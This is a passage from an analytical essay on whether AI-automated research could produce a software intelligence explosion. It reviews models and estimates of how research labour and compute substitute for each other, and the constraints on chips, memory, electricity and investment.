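To turn this into a feedback loop, Whitfill and Wu suppose that an AI system arrives which can fully replace a human researcher. Running one copy takes c units of inference compute. If the company has I units, and better algorithms let it run more copies on the same chips, total research labour becomes

L = H + A × I/c

where H is the number of human researchers. They then hold the chips and the human staff fixed and ask whether A can still grow explosively. Once AI supplies most of the labour, L grows in proportion to A, and the result depends on the elasticity.

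| Elasticity | Effect of more labour | Progress eventually follows | Explosion if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Effort rises to a ceiling and stops | A^φ | φ > 1 |
| Exactly 1 | Effort keeps rising, but only by labour's weight | A^(φ + (1 − γ)λ) | φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1 |
| Above 1 | Effort eventually rises in step with labour | A^(φ + λ) | φ + λ > 1 |

In each row, progress accelerates when the exponent on A is greater than 1. The condition in the top row is very hard to meet. If φ were above 1, discoveries would make further discoveries so much easier that a fixed team of humans could produce an explosion without any AI. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible, so in their model a software explosion needs an elasticity of at least 1.

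This argument is incomplete because the equation lets better algorithms multiply research labour but not experiments, although a more efficient training method also reduces the computing power each experiment needs. If A multiplied both inputs, effort would rise in proportion to A whatever the elasticity, and the condition would return to φ + λ > 1, even if the inputs were complements. The efficiency of research labour and of experiments might improve at different rates, but both would have to keep improving to overcome the limit on computing power.

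More efficient algorithms don't ease the limit on computing power if a useful experiment has to be close in size to the company's largest training run. An algorithm that halves the computing power an experiment needs also lets the company train a stronger frontier model on the same chips. The next idea must then work on that stronger model, so the company can run no more near-frontier experiments than before. Whether experiments have to grow along with the frontier therefore matters a great deal, and Whitfill and Wu's attempt to measure the elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing power faces the same problem.

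### Opposite estimates from the same data

They collected 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their method relies on prices. A company that wants a given amount of research at the lowest cost will use more compute per researcher as compute becomes cheaper relative to salaries, and it will shift further if one can easily replace the other:

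ln(K/H) = constant + σ × ln(wage/price of compute)

The price of compute fell steeply over the period, and companies greatly increased the compute they used per employee. The estimated elasticity of substitution between compute and labour is 2.58, which makes them strong substitutes.

A second version counts experiments instead of raw compute. The number of near-frontier experiments a company can run is

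E = x × K/T

where T is the compute for frontier training and x is the benefit of extrapolating from smaller trials. If a trial a thousandth of the full size is informative enough, x is 1,000. With this change the estimate drops to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero, at which extra researchers without extra experiments would achieve nothing.

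Both versions use the same data, which show companies spending a growing share of their research money on compute, but they use different prices. One uses the price of computing, which fell. Buyers who spend a growing share of their money on something as it gets cheaper are readily switching to it. The other uses the price of a near-frontier experiment, which rose even faster than salaries because frontier models grew so fast. If companies spent a growing share on compute even as experiments became more expensive, they probably can't do without it.

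Neither estimate is strong. Whitfill and Wu had no data on research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute for every company in every year, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. If the true fraction was constant but not a third, the results would change little, but a fraction that changed over time could distort both. The second estimate is affected most, because a constant fraction means that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, which is close to assuming the answer. It also puts the same compute series on both sides of the equation. Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate could be "badly wrong". The size of the fraction is also disputed. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that final training runs used only 10% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 and experiments used the other 90%.

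The estimate of 2.58 is also uncertain. When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices in a different way, it fell to 0.89. They describe the results of such checks as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below the important threshold of 1. Using only the years from 2020 gives 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67, which is too imprecise to rule out 1. The evidence also covers only human researchers, since the method assumes that AI contributed no research labour before 2025. An AI workforce that can read every past experiment might use scarce compute better than people did, or might waste it on variations of the same idea.

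### Returns to research effort

If labour can replace compute, an explosion still requires the growing workforce to outrun the growing difficulty of new ideas. The returns to research effort, r, measure this balance. The supplement by Chan and colleagues writes the rate of progress as

dA/dt = A^(1 − β) × E^λ

where E is now effective research labour and β says how quickly ideas get harder to find. Under full automation, E is proportional to A, so the growth rate of A rises over time if λ is greater than β. Defining r as λ/β gives the familiar condition that r must exceed 1. It is the same as Whitfill and Wu's condition for an elasticity above 1, with φ written as 1 − β.

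Much of the debate about r therefore rests on the assumption that compute won't limit progress. At an elasticity of exactly 1, only labour's share of the effort feeds back, and r has to exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 2 with equal weights and about 1.8 with Tadepalli's. At an elasticity below 1, no plausible value of r is enough, unless better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for the necessary experiments.

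Chan and colleagues take their figures from Ho and Whitfill's essay for Epoch AI, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). Ho and Whitfill used historical data from three areas of AI research and measured each area's labour force by counting the different authors who published in it. Their central estimate of r is 1.89 for language models, with a 90% interval of 1.07 to 3.21, and 1.26 for computer vision, with an interval of 0.73 to 2.09. The interval for the third area is 0.38 to 2.71. Only the language-model interval lies wholly above 1, and none of the central estimates reaches the 2 needed when the elasticity is 1 and the weights are equal.

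Chan and colleagues used the averages of these estimates to calculate how quickly progress would accelerate after full automation. Their average for λ is 1.40, which means that doubling the number of researchers would more than double the speed of progress. Whitfill and Wu's model doesn't allow this. If λ is lowered to 1 and r stays the same, progress takes about 23 months to become ten times faster, instead of about 17. That is still very fast, so the high λ matters less than the calculation's omission of compute.

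Chan and colleagues list reasons the true r could be higher or lower than estimated. AI companies expanded their compute rapidly during the years in the data, so some gains attributed to researchers may have come from extra compute. The Transformer, for instance, brings large gains in large training runs but fairly small gains in small ones. With compute fixed, r would be lower than the historical estimates. But r could also be higher, because most estimates ignore progress made after a model's main training. They also treat a more capable system as equivalent to a larger number of ordinary ones, which undervalues it if no number of mediocre researchers can replace an exceptional one. Economists have tested these equations mainly on technologies that grew by a few per cent a year.

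### The strength of the loop in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues asked whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain itself before full automation. They multiply its links together. Each link is an elasticity in the wider sense: the percentage change in one quantity that follows a 1% change in another. Acceleration sustains itself if

(return to research) × (effect of capability on research effort) × (effect of algorithms on capability) > 1

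They use 1 for the return to research, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have each roughly tripled every year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. Past models suggest that each doubling of algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. For the loop to keep its strength, those 4.5 points must in turn double research effort, or raise it by about 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so it would have had to make Anthropic's research 15% more productive than Opus 4.7 did.

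The actual productivity gain appears smaller than the loop needs. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than the model that Anthropic released alongside Claude Code in February 2025, and the company's staff later reported that AI had made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded, which is a little over half of what the loop needs. The fourfold figure is probably too high, so the loop may be weaker still.

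But 9% is an average over more than a year, and they think the gain per point has been rising. To meet the threshold over the whole period, research would have had to become almost 12 times as productive. According to Cotra, Anthropic's staff were informally reporting a labour gain of about that size by November. But they were using more capable models by then, so the gain per point was smaller than the comparison suggests. Labour is also only part of research effort.

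The threshold also depends on the estimate of algorithmic progress. Cunningham and colleagues cite several estimates, which give quite different thresholds when put into their formula with research inputs still tripling every year.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Required gain in research per point | Is 9% enough? |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 18% | No |
| 3-fold (their choice) | 15% | No |
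| 3.5-fold | 13% | No |
| 10-fold | 7% | Yes |

The bottom row probably exaggerates. If algorithms now improve tenfold a year, research inputs have almost certainly grown more than threefold a year too, which raises the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. "Not yet self-sustaining" is a reasonable reading of the calibration, but the margin is narrower than the gap between 9% and 15% implies.

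Limited compute affects the middle link. If labour and experiments are complements, better AI researchers add less and less research effort once they are using all the chips available for experiments, so the gain per point would eventually fall. The paper proposes checking this from a company's accounts. When a company divides its budget sensibly, an input's share of spending shows how much the company would gain from 1% more of that input. Older research suggests that one point of capability is worth about 15–30% more AI researchers. To turn that into 15% more research effort, a company would have to spend at least half of its research budget on running AI researchers. Companies have published almost nothing about this share.

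Even a loop that passes the threshold might improve only some abilities. Cunningham and colleagues separate the narrow abilities that help to find better algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. Their condition depends only on the narrow ones, so the loop could sustain itself while AI made much slower progress at work whose results are hard to check. Narrow progress can also stall. If training needs two processes that use the same amount of compute, reducing one to almost none can at most double overall efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes growth spurts, but they also allow that a narrow system might discover a far more efficient way to learn, and so speed up progress everywhere.

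### More copies or more capable ones

The usual equation for r treats researchers as interchangeable, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) instead models research as a large set of tasks. In this model, capability is the share of tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks per unit of inference compute.

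He finds that a software explosion requires both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people become the bottleneck. If only capability improves, the company spreads the same number of AI researchers over more and more tasks. Full automation never arrives in the model, but a software explosion can still happen if the share of work left to people shrinks quickly enough.

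To estimate capability, Tadepalli combined METR's task-length measurements with the spread of task lengths in the same tests. He estimates that each time the length of task AI can complete doubles, AI takes over about 60% of the research work that people still do. The returns on capability are 3.45, well above the threshold of 1, but the returns on efficiency are only 1.07. When he varied the uncertain inputs across their plausible ranges, both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of simulations, and efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80%. He warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion.

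Ho and Whitfill's estimate of r for language models, 1.89, is based on the compute needed to train a model, but the number of AI researchers a company can deploy depends on the compute needed to run one. Tadepalli's estimate of 1.07 draws mainly on evidence about the compute needed to run models, and it is so close to 1 that even small additional obstacles could bring r below that threshold.

His model leaves out experimental compute, which is one such obstacle. If compute had a weight of just 10% at an elasticity of 1, and had grown as fast as the research staff, the part of the return that comes from labour would be about 0.96, and the acceleration would fade. The model also includes AI systems with better research judgement than the best people only as a gain in efficiency, which could matter as much in the other direction. The rate of efficiency gains alone accounts for 45% of the uncertainty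 in his result, and published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten.

### The time each round takes

All of these thresholds concern whether progress accelerates, not how fast it can go. Equations in which improvement is continuous can give a misleading idea of that speed. For example, by the end of Chan and colleagues' calculation, software quality doubles in about two weeks, much less time than a frontier training run now takes.

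*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* instead models progress in separate rounds. If each round takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number of rounds fit into any finite period, so progress can't become infinite within it, however much each round achieves. Growth can still be faster than exponential, and the paper presents this as the default outcome for a strong feedback loop. An r above 1 is therefore compatible with very rapid progress but does not imply the infinite progress in finite time that the simplest equation produces.

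*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) independently derives a similar threshold. It divides the gain that AI brings to later research by the rate at which further progress gets harder. When this ratio is above 1, small improvements grow from one development cycle to the next. If the ratio is 1.5 and a cycle takes six months, an improvement's effect can grow at most about 2.25-fold in a year, even with unlimited research activity in between.

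In Burtsev's basic model, more compute speeds up progress but doesn't change whether progress amplifies itself. This agrees with Whitfill and Wu's model when the elasticity is exactly 1, where compute multiplies the speed but does not appear in the exponent. It would not hold if compute and research labour were strong complements, because adding chips would then also raise the limit on what a company's researchers can do. Burtsev also concludes that fast progress is poor evidence of a self-sustaining loop, because a company can advance quickly by spending heavily, and a loop that has just become self-sustaining may look like ordinary growth for some time.

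He also applies the threshold to groups of companies. For example, two companies might each get 0.7 of what they need from their own improvements and 0.4 from the other's, through published papers, shared tools or staff who change jobs. Neither could sustain acceleration alone, but together each gets 1.1 times what it needs. This would not show up in calculations based on one company's data.

### Training compute at Anthropic

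*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published in December 2026 by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, reports that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years (Kaplan, 2026). Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Outside estimates had typically been too high. *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites a clarification that this figure includes the training that follows the main run (backslashN, 2026).

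The statement weakens the idea that better models require ever larger training runs. It also affects Whitfill and Wu's second estimate, which depends on frontier runs growing at least as fast as research compute. If a company's research compute grows while its largest runs stay about the same size, it can run more near-frontier experiments every year. Their data end in 2024, so this doesn't refute the estimate for the years it covers, but the constant ratio of research compute to frontier run size may not hold in 2026.

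That does not mean labour can replace experimental compute. A company may have found its better algorithms by running an enormous number of experiments. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Some algorithmic gains also depend on scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite research finding that algorithms for the main training run improved about 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold at the frontier. A small trial could miss such an improvement or make it look too minor to pursue.

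### How to measure the elasticity

Whitfill and Wu hope to run randomised trials, and Ho and Whitfill argue that experiments are now the best way to learn whether more labour can make up for limited compute. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute. Because that would be expensive, they propose either using AI agents as the labour or asking research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

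The survey is unlikely to reveal the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute. With equal weights and fixed compute, doubling labour multiplies research effort by 1.33 at an elasticity of 0.5, by 1.41 at 1 and by 1.47 at 2.5, and managers cannot estimate the effect accurately enough to tell these values apart. The differences become large only when the ratio of labour to compute changes a lot, which was hardly possible with human staff but is easy with AI agents.

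A company could also reverse the experiment by cutting a team's experimental compute and keeping its labour fixed. The production function depends on the ratio of the inputs, so this provides the same information as adding labour, and it frees chips instead of using them. The table shows how much research effort would remain, again with equal weights.

| Compute left to the team | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2.5 |
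|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 67% | 71% | 73% |
| A tenth | 18% | 32% | 46% |
| A hundredth | 2% | 10% | 35% |

The experiment would need to test teams at several levels of compute, because a single cut in compute can't separate the elasticity of substitution from the weights on labour and compute, which are also unknown. Kaplan describes pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before any later training, as an excellent research tool. It would be convenient for scoring the teams' improvements, although it doesn't capture what later training adds.

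An improvement counts only if it works in a full-size model. Teams with little compute might be very good at finding tricks that help only small models, and the trial would then overstate how far labour can replace computing power. The company would need to test a sample of each team's results in a large training run.

Disclosure would also help most on this question. Alongside the record of research compute that would test Tadepalli's objection, a company could report the size of its largest training run and of its experiments each year, and how often the experiments' results held up at full size. If experiments a thousandth of the size of the largest run have stayed reliable as that run grew, Whitfill and Wu's estimate based on raw compute is the better guide. If companies had to enlarge their experiments in step with the largest run, the estimate near zero is more accurate. Chan and colleagues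 want governments to consider requiring companies to report how they divide research spending among people, experiments and running AI systems. Those reports would also supply the share missing from Cunningham and colleagues' calculation. Anthropic already publishes some figures on how it allocates compute, but not how often the results of its small experiments hold up at full size. Companies could release that rate without revealing any of the algorithms they tested.

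## How fast energy and chip supply can grow

Nobody has yet reliably measured whether more research labour can make up for limited computing power. If it can't, the pace of automated research will depend on how quickly other companies can make chips, build data centres and supply them with electricity.

The supply of AI chips is still growing fast. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling roughly every nine months. It grew about sixfold in 2023, when Nvidia's H100 chip set off a surge. Growth may have slowed a little further since 2024, but the slowdown isn't statistically significant, and the figures don't yet include sales of Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of chips.

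At a growth rate of 2.5-fold a year, about 60% of the world's AI computing capacity is less than a year old. If chip production stopped expanding, the effect on total capacity would build gradually. With sales held at today's rate and no old chips wearing out, capacity would still grow about 1.8-fold in one year and 2.6-fold in two, compared with 2.5-fold and 6.3-fold if production kept expanding.

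### Making the chips

An AI chip combines logic, the circuits that do the arithmetic, with high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep the logic busy. TSMC makes nearly all the advanced logic, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of the memory. TSMC then joins the two in a step called advanced packaging. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) explains that production grows only as fast as the slowest of these steps. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that the manufacturers need to print the finest circuits.

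The main bottleneck in AI chip production has changed since 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) tracks how much of the world's supply of chip components goes to the American chip designers Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD. In late 2024 and early 2025, these four companies used nearly all of TSMC's main packaging capacity. TSMC expanded that capacity, and the shortage eased during 2025.

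Memory is now the main limit on chip supply, although chip sales have kept growing 2.5-fold a year. The four chip designers used nearly all of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in the second half of 2025, and its three makers have effectively sold out. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines. Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027, as does the International Energy Agency (IEA) in *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026).

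Logic chips have been easier to get because the same factories also make chips for phones, PCs and networking equipment. The four designers took only about 11% of the most advanced wafers (the silicon discs from which manufacturers cut chips) in 2024 and 2025, so they could get more by outbidding other customers. But raising their share to half would increase their supply only a bit more than fourfold, and further growth would require better chips or new factories, which take years to build and equip. Epoch AI expects logic to become a more serious bottleneck over the next few years.

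Making chips takes time even when every step has spare capacity. Epoch AI assumes five months from the start of a wafer to a finished chip in its model of Huawei's output.

### Buildings and electricity

In September 2026 Epoch AI put the largest operating AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, at about 946 megawatts of IT power, the electricity that reaches the computing equipment. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, the record for IT power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Epoch AI also found that the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months. Power at the record site therefore grows about 2.3-fold a year and computing capacity about 3.3-fold, so computing capacity per watt grows about 40% a year, the same rate at which chips are becoming more energy-efficient.

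Construction times vary widely. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, brought a 140-megawatt data centre online in 122 days, but Huawei's buildings at a site in Inner Mongolia have taken about two years from the start of work on the shell to nearly full operation. In *Huawei Horinger* (2026), Epoch AI allows three months to install the servers once a building is complete.

Electricity supply can take longer to expand. More than 2,500 gigawatts of projects, including power plants, batteries and data centres, are waiting for grid connections around the world, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030*. Some American developers plan to avoid the queue by burning natural gas on site. But a reliable onsite supply requires generating capacity 30–70% above the data centre's demand, and only about a fifth of these projects had begun clearing land or building. Turbines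 are also scarce after orders rose 70% in 2025, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. By the end of 2025, data centre companies had agreements covering 45 gigawatts of small nuclear reactors, but the IEA doesn't expect the first of them before about 2030.

| Link | Time it takes to expand | Situation in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced packaging | About a year, judging by 2025 | Tight, but no longer the main limit |
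| High-bandwidth memory | Nearly three years from the start of the shortage, if it ends after 2027 | The main limit |
| Advanced logic | Quick while AI companies can outbid others; years for new factories | Likely to tighten |
| Data centre building | Four months at the fastest; about two years for Huawei's | Record site power doubling every ten months |
| Grid connection | Often years | Over 2,500 gigawatts of projects waiting |
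| Onsite gas power | Depends on turbine deliveries | 15–27 gigawatts possible by 2030 |
| Small nuclear reactors | Four years or more | First ones due around 2030 |

Experts disagree about how serious the electricity problem is. Several Epoch AI researchers argued in December 2025 that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, gives the main reason: energy costs little compared with chips, so a company that can afford the chips can probably pay extra to get power quickly. The IEA puts more weight on delays and says bottlenecks have made the most aggressive near-term forecasts less likely. The memory shortage supports the Epoch AI researchers' view for now, since companies would be unlikely to compete so hard for chips they didn't expect to have the power to run.

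Power looks like a bigger problem later in the decade. AI data centres had about 30 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2025. If computing capacity keeps growing 2.5-fold a year and energy efficiency improves by 40% a year, they will need about 170 gigawatts by the end of 2028 and 540 by the end of 2030. For comparison, American industry used an average of 120 gigawatts in 2025.

The published forecasts are much lower. The IEA expects electricity use by AI-focused data centres to triple between 2025 and 2030, or grow about 25% a year. With the same gains in efficiency, computing would grow only about 1.7-fold a year. Ostrovsky writes that AI data centres in the United States alone could demand 100 gigawatts by the end of the decade if current trends continue. Drawing that much power all year, they would use about 880 terawatt-hours, nearly as much as the 950 the IEA projects for all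 data centres worldwide, including those that don't run AI. If the IEA is right, the current growth in chips can't last until 2030.

### China: plenty of power, few chips

A shortage of chips can limit AI computing power even where electricity is plentiful, as in China. Since 2011, China has added as much generating capacity as the entire US grid contains, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*. But Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that only about 10% of the world's new AI computing power since 2022 has gone to China, including the chips it makes itself, compared with 72% to the United States.

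US export controls are a large part of the reason. Since October 2022 they have restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. The US government tightened the rules in 2023 and again in April 2025, then partly loosened them later that year. The United States and its allies also restrict the machines and components that China would need to make comparable chips. However, Epoch AI's central estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total computing power. The true figure could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

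Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make about 1.5 million of them in 2026, a quarter as many as Nvidia. They will supply less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's because each one is much weaker. Memory is the tightest constraint here too. Chinese companies stockpiled over 10 million stacks of foreign HBM before US controls took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Only about 240,000 of the 2026 chips use Chinese-made HBM, and half of the 1.5 million use slower memory.

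More memory would not solve the problem for long. In 2026, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese manufacturers alone can supply to Huawei, and Epoch AI expects that gap to shrink to 11 times by 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory would grow from 2.7 to 9 times, because TSMC can make denser chips than any Chinese factory.

Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, shows how much cheap electricity can compensate for less efficient hardware. It has 170 megawatts of IT power and the computing capacity of about 81,000 H100s. That is 18% of Colossus 2's power but only around 7% of its computing capacity, so Horinger uses roughly two and a half times as much electricity for the same amount of computing. *Huawei's brute force AI tactic seems to be working*, in Tom's Hardware, reported a similar 2.3-fold difference between an earlier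 Huawei system and its Nvidia rival. Cheap power makes the extra electricity affordable, but the site also cost more to build per unit of computing. Epoch AI's estimates put the cost at about $79,000 per H100-equivalent, against $50,000 for a large data centre that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana.

Chinese developers have nevertheless stayed fairly close behind. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the best open-weight model in cybersecurity, GLM-5.3 from China's Z.ai, six to seven months behind the best closed models. Another Chinese model, Kimi K2.6, scored about as well on the Epoch Capabilities Index as OpenAI's GPT-5 had in August 2025. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese-made accelerators, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines. But DeepSeek failed to complete a training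 run for its R2 model on Huawei's chips, despite help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* attributes much of the preference for Western chips to weaker software.

A delay of six or seven months is surprisingly short given that China has about a seventh of America's share of new computing power. Better algorithms explain only part of it. If they cut the training compute for a given ability to a third each year, a company seven months behind still needs a little over half as much compute as the leader did. The rest may come from copying, since followers can read published research, learn from the leaders' models and skip experiments that others have already run. China's record is therefore good evidence that scarce chips don't keep a capable follower far behind, but much weaker evidence that a company short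 of chips could make the discoveries first, as a self-sustaining loop at the frontier would require.

Export policy could soon change the comparison. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Companies seeking a licence to export the H200 must show that the sales won't reduce supplies for American customers, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*. That will be hard to show during a memory shortage, because two H200s contain almost as much high-bandwidth memory as one of Nvidia's newer B300s.

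### How AI could loosen the limits

The fastest help would come from software that gets more out of installed chips. In speculative decoding, for example, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them at once. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* estimates that this multiplies a system's total output by 1.6 to 2. It also fitted its model to real systems and found that they used about 65% of the chips' theoretical arithmetic speed and 30% of their memory speed. Some of the loss is unavoidable because chips spend time communicating with one another, but an AI agent that recovered some of the rest could add capacity as soon as a company installed the new code.

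Newer hardware is also helping. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while ordinary computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Its index accounts for memory and communication between chips, which matter a great deal when agents work through long documents. The increase comes from chips, so software gains would add to it.

Customers may use up much of this extra capacity. Epoch AI's rough measures suggest that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year. A company that gives its extra capacity to automated researchers has to turn away paying users, unless its efficiency improves faster than demand grows.

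Better chip designs take longer to have an effect than better software. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve had simplified an arithmetic circuit for a future Google chip and found a scheduling rule that recovered about 0.7% of Google's computing resources. The scheduling rule could be used immediately, but the circuit had to wait for the chip. After a chip has been designed and tested, manufacturing takes five months and installation takes three, so the first chips start working at least eight months after the design is final. The effect could then spread quickly, because most of the world's computing capacity is recent. A design used in every new chip would reach more than half of all capacity within about a year.

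AI can also help get more out of electricity grids. The IEA finds that better grid technology and more flexible connection rules could make room for up to 1,600 gigawatts of the waiting projects in the near term. Ostrovsky cites an estimate that the American grid could have 76 gigawatts of spare capacity if data centres partly shut down at peak times, cutting their yearly consumption by 0.25%. Software can plan those shutdowns, and the IEA notes that operators already use AI to monitor equipment and prevent failures. But utilities and regulators still have to agree to new arrangements. Developers could also spread a training run over several sites, which avoids the limits of any single power plant but doesn't reduce the total power needed.

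Construction planning could improve too, as the difference between 122 days and two years suggests, but planning doesn't explain all of that difference. xAI got power quickly for its Colossus 1 site in Memphis by setting up gas turbines, reportedly without pollution controls, and nitrogen dioxide levels in the area rose sharply. Better scheduling can't make up for a shortage of turbines or shorten a dispute with neighbours. None of these measures can produce much more memory before the new production lines open.

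### What slower growth in compute would do

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated how a slowdown would affect the task lengths that METR measures, known as time horizons. Their model has two parts. A model's time horizon depends on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms, and those algorithms improve only through experimental compute. If training and experimental compute grow together, then

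growth of time horizon = γ × (1 + r) × growth of compute

Growth here means the rate at which a quantity's logarithm increases. The parameter γ, which measures how strongly the time horizon responds to training compute, is estimated at about 0.45. The return to research, r, is here the return to experimental compute, and one estimate for OpenAI puts it at about 0.95. If compute grows fourfold a year, these values give a time horizon that doubles every 6.8 months, close to the seven months METR measured for 2019 to 2025. If compute only doubles each year, its logarithm rises half as fast, and the time horizon doubles every 13.6 months.

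Under OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028, the model forecasts that AI that can complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because less of the progress towards them happens before the slowdown. The delays get longer if the benefit of extra training compute also shrinks as models grow.

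The evidence for a constant γ comes from two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members use nearly the same methods but different amounts of compute. A single slope fits them reasonably well over about four orders of magnitude, with some levelling off at the top. Whitfill and colleagues don't consider this decisive.

Later progress is harder to reconcile with the model. Sales growth, as measured by Epoch AI, fell from sixfold a year in 2023 to 2.5-fold a year afterwards, which roughly halves the growth of the logarithm. If all companies' research compute had slowed by as much, time horizons should have started doubling about half as often. Instead, they doubled more often. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found a doubling time of 131 days since 2023, and more recent measurements put it at about three months. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* links a similar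 acceleration in its own index to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. A LessWrong post, *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, argues that companies made this extra progress without increasing their compute any faster than before.

However, worldwide sales are a poor measure of the leading companies' compute. Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, so both have probably been getting a larger share of the world's chips. A rising share can hide a slowdown in total supply for some years, but it can't keep rising forever. The time horizon is also disputed. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalyses METR's data with different statistical models and questions how useful the measure is.

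The faster trend changes the forecast even if the model is right. If time horizons keep doubling every three months, AI may be able to do month-long tasks before compute growth slows in 2028. The slowdown would then delay only harder milestones.

The model's most important assumption, that research labour doesn't limit progress, excludes a software-driven explosion. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add human staff growing 1.6-fold a year, at an elasticity of substitution of 1. Halving the growth of compute then reduces the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. But AI agents could make research labour grow much faster. If it grew tenfold a year, and compute had been growing fourfold, the same formula gives a reduction of only about 28%. In a later note for METR, Whitfill and Tom Cunningham wrote that the evidence for any particular bottleneck was not overwhelming and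 that they couldn't rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities".

### What a fixed stock of chips would and would not stop

Cunningham and colleagues treat compute for training, for experiments and for running AI systems as separate possible bottlenecks. A shortage of chips affects all three, but software can partly make up for it in each case. This is least certain for experiments, where it depends on small trials remaining a reliable guide to large models.

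Progress would therefore continue for some time if the supply of chips stopped growing. In the model by Whitfill and colleagues, experiments are the only source of better algorithms. Even there, algorithms keep improving when experimental compute is fixed, but each doubling of efficiency takes longer than the one before. The test of a self-sustaining software loop is whether each doubling takes less time than the last while a company's research compute stays flat.

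No leading company has yet let its research compute stay flat for long, but the memory shortage may force some to expand it more slowly in 2027. With r at 0.95, the compute-only model predicts that algorithmic efficiency will grow about 3.7-fold a year while experimental compute grows fourfold, and about 1.9-fold once that growth slows to twofold. A company could test this by recording each quarter how much compute it spends on experiments and how much training compute it needs to reach the same score. If efficiency kept improving nearly fourfold a year for several quarters after the slowdown, labour and better software would be compensating for the slower growth in compute. If the improvement fell towards twofold, experiments would be limiting progress. One or two quarters of data would not be enough, because ideas that researchers tested before the slowdown would still be reaching new models.

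China offers a second test, since its stockpile of foreign memory is due to run out in 2026. If chips are the main limit, Chinese models should fall more than six or seven months behind during 2027 and 2028. A stable gap would suggest that software and copying can make up for a shortage of chips. Large imports of H200s or more smuggling would spoil this test.

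## Whether investors will keep paying for it

Even if factories and power companies could supply everything AI companies ordered, somebody would have to pay for it before it earned anything. Companies pay for experiments as they run them, and most experiments never lead to a product. Data centres tie up more money, and for longer. South (2026) notes in *3 Cloud Giants Are Pouring Billions Into AI* that a large cloud company commits to land, power and chips years before they bring in any revenue.

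Fast growth makes this wait expensive. As an illustration, suppose that compute costs 60% of the revenue it will eventually support, and that someone pays for it L years in advance. If revenue grows g-fold a year, the bill due today, as a multiple of today's revenue, is

0.6 × g^L

| Yearly growth in revenue | Bill if paid one year ahead | Bill if paid two years ahead |
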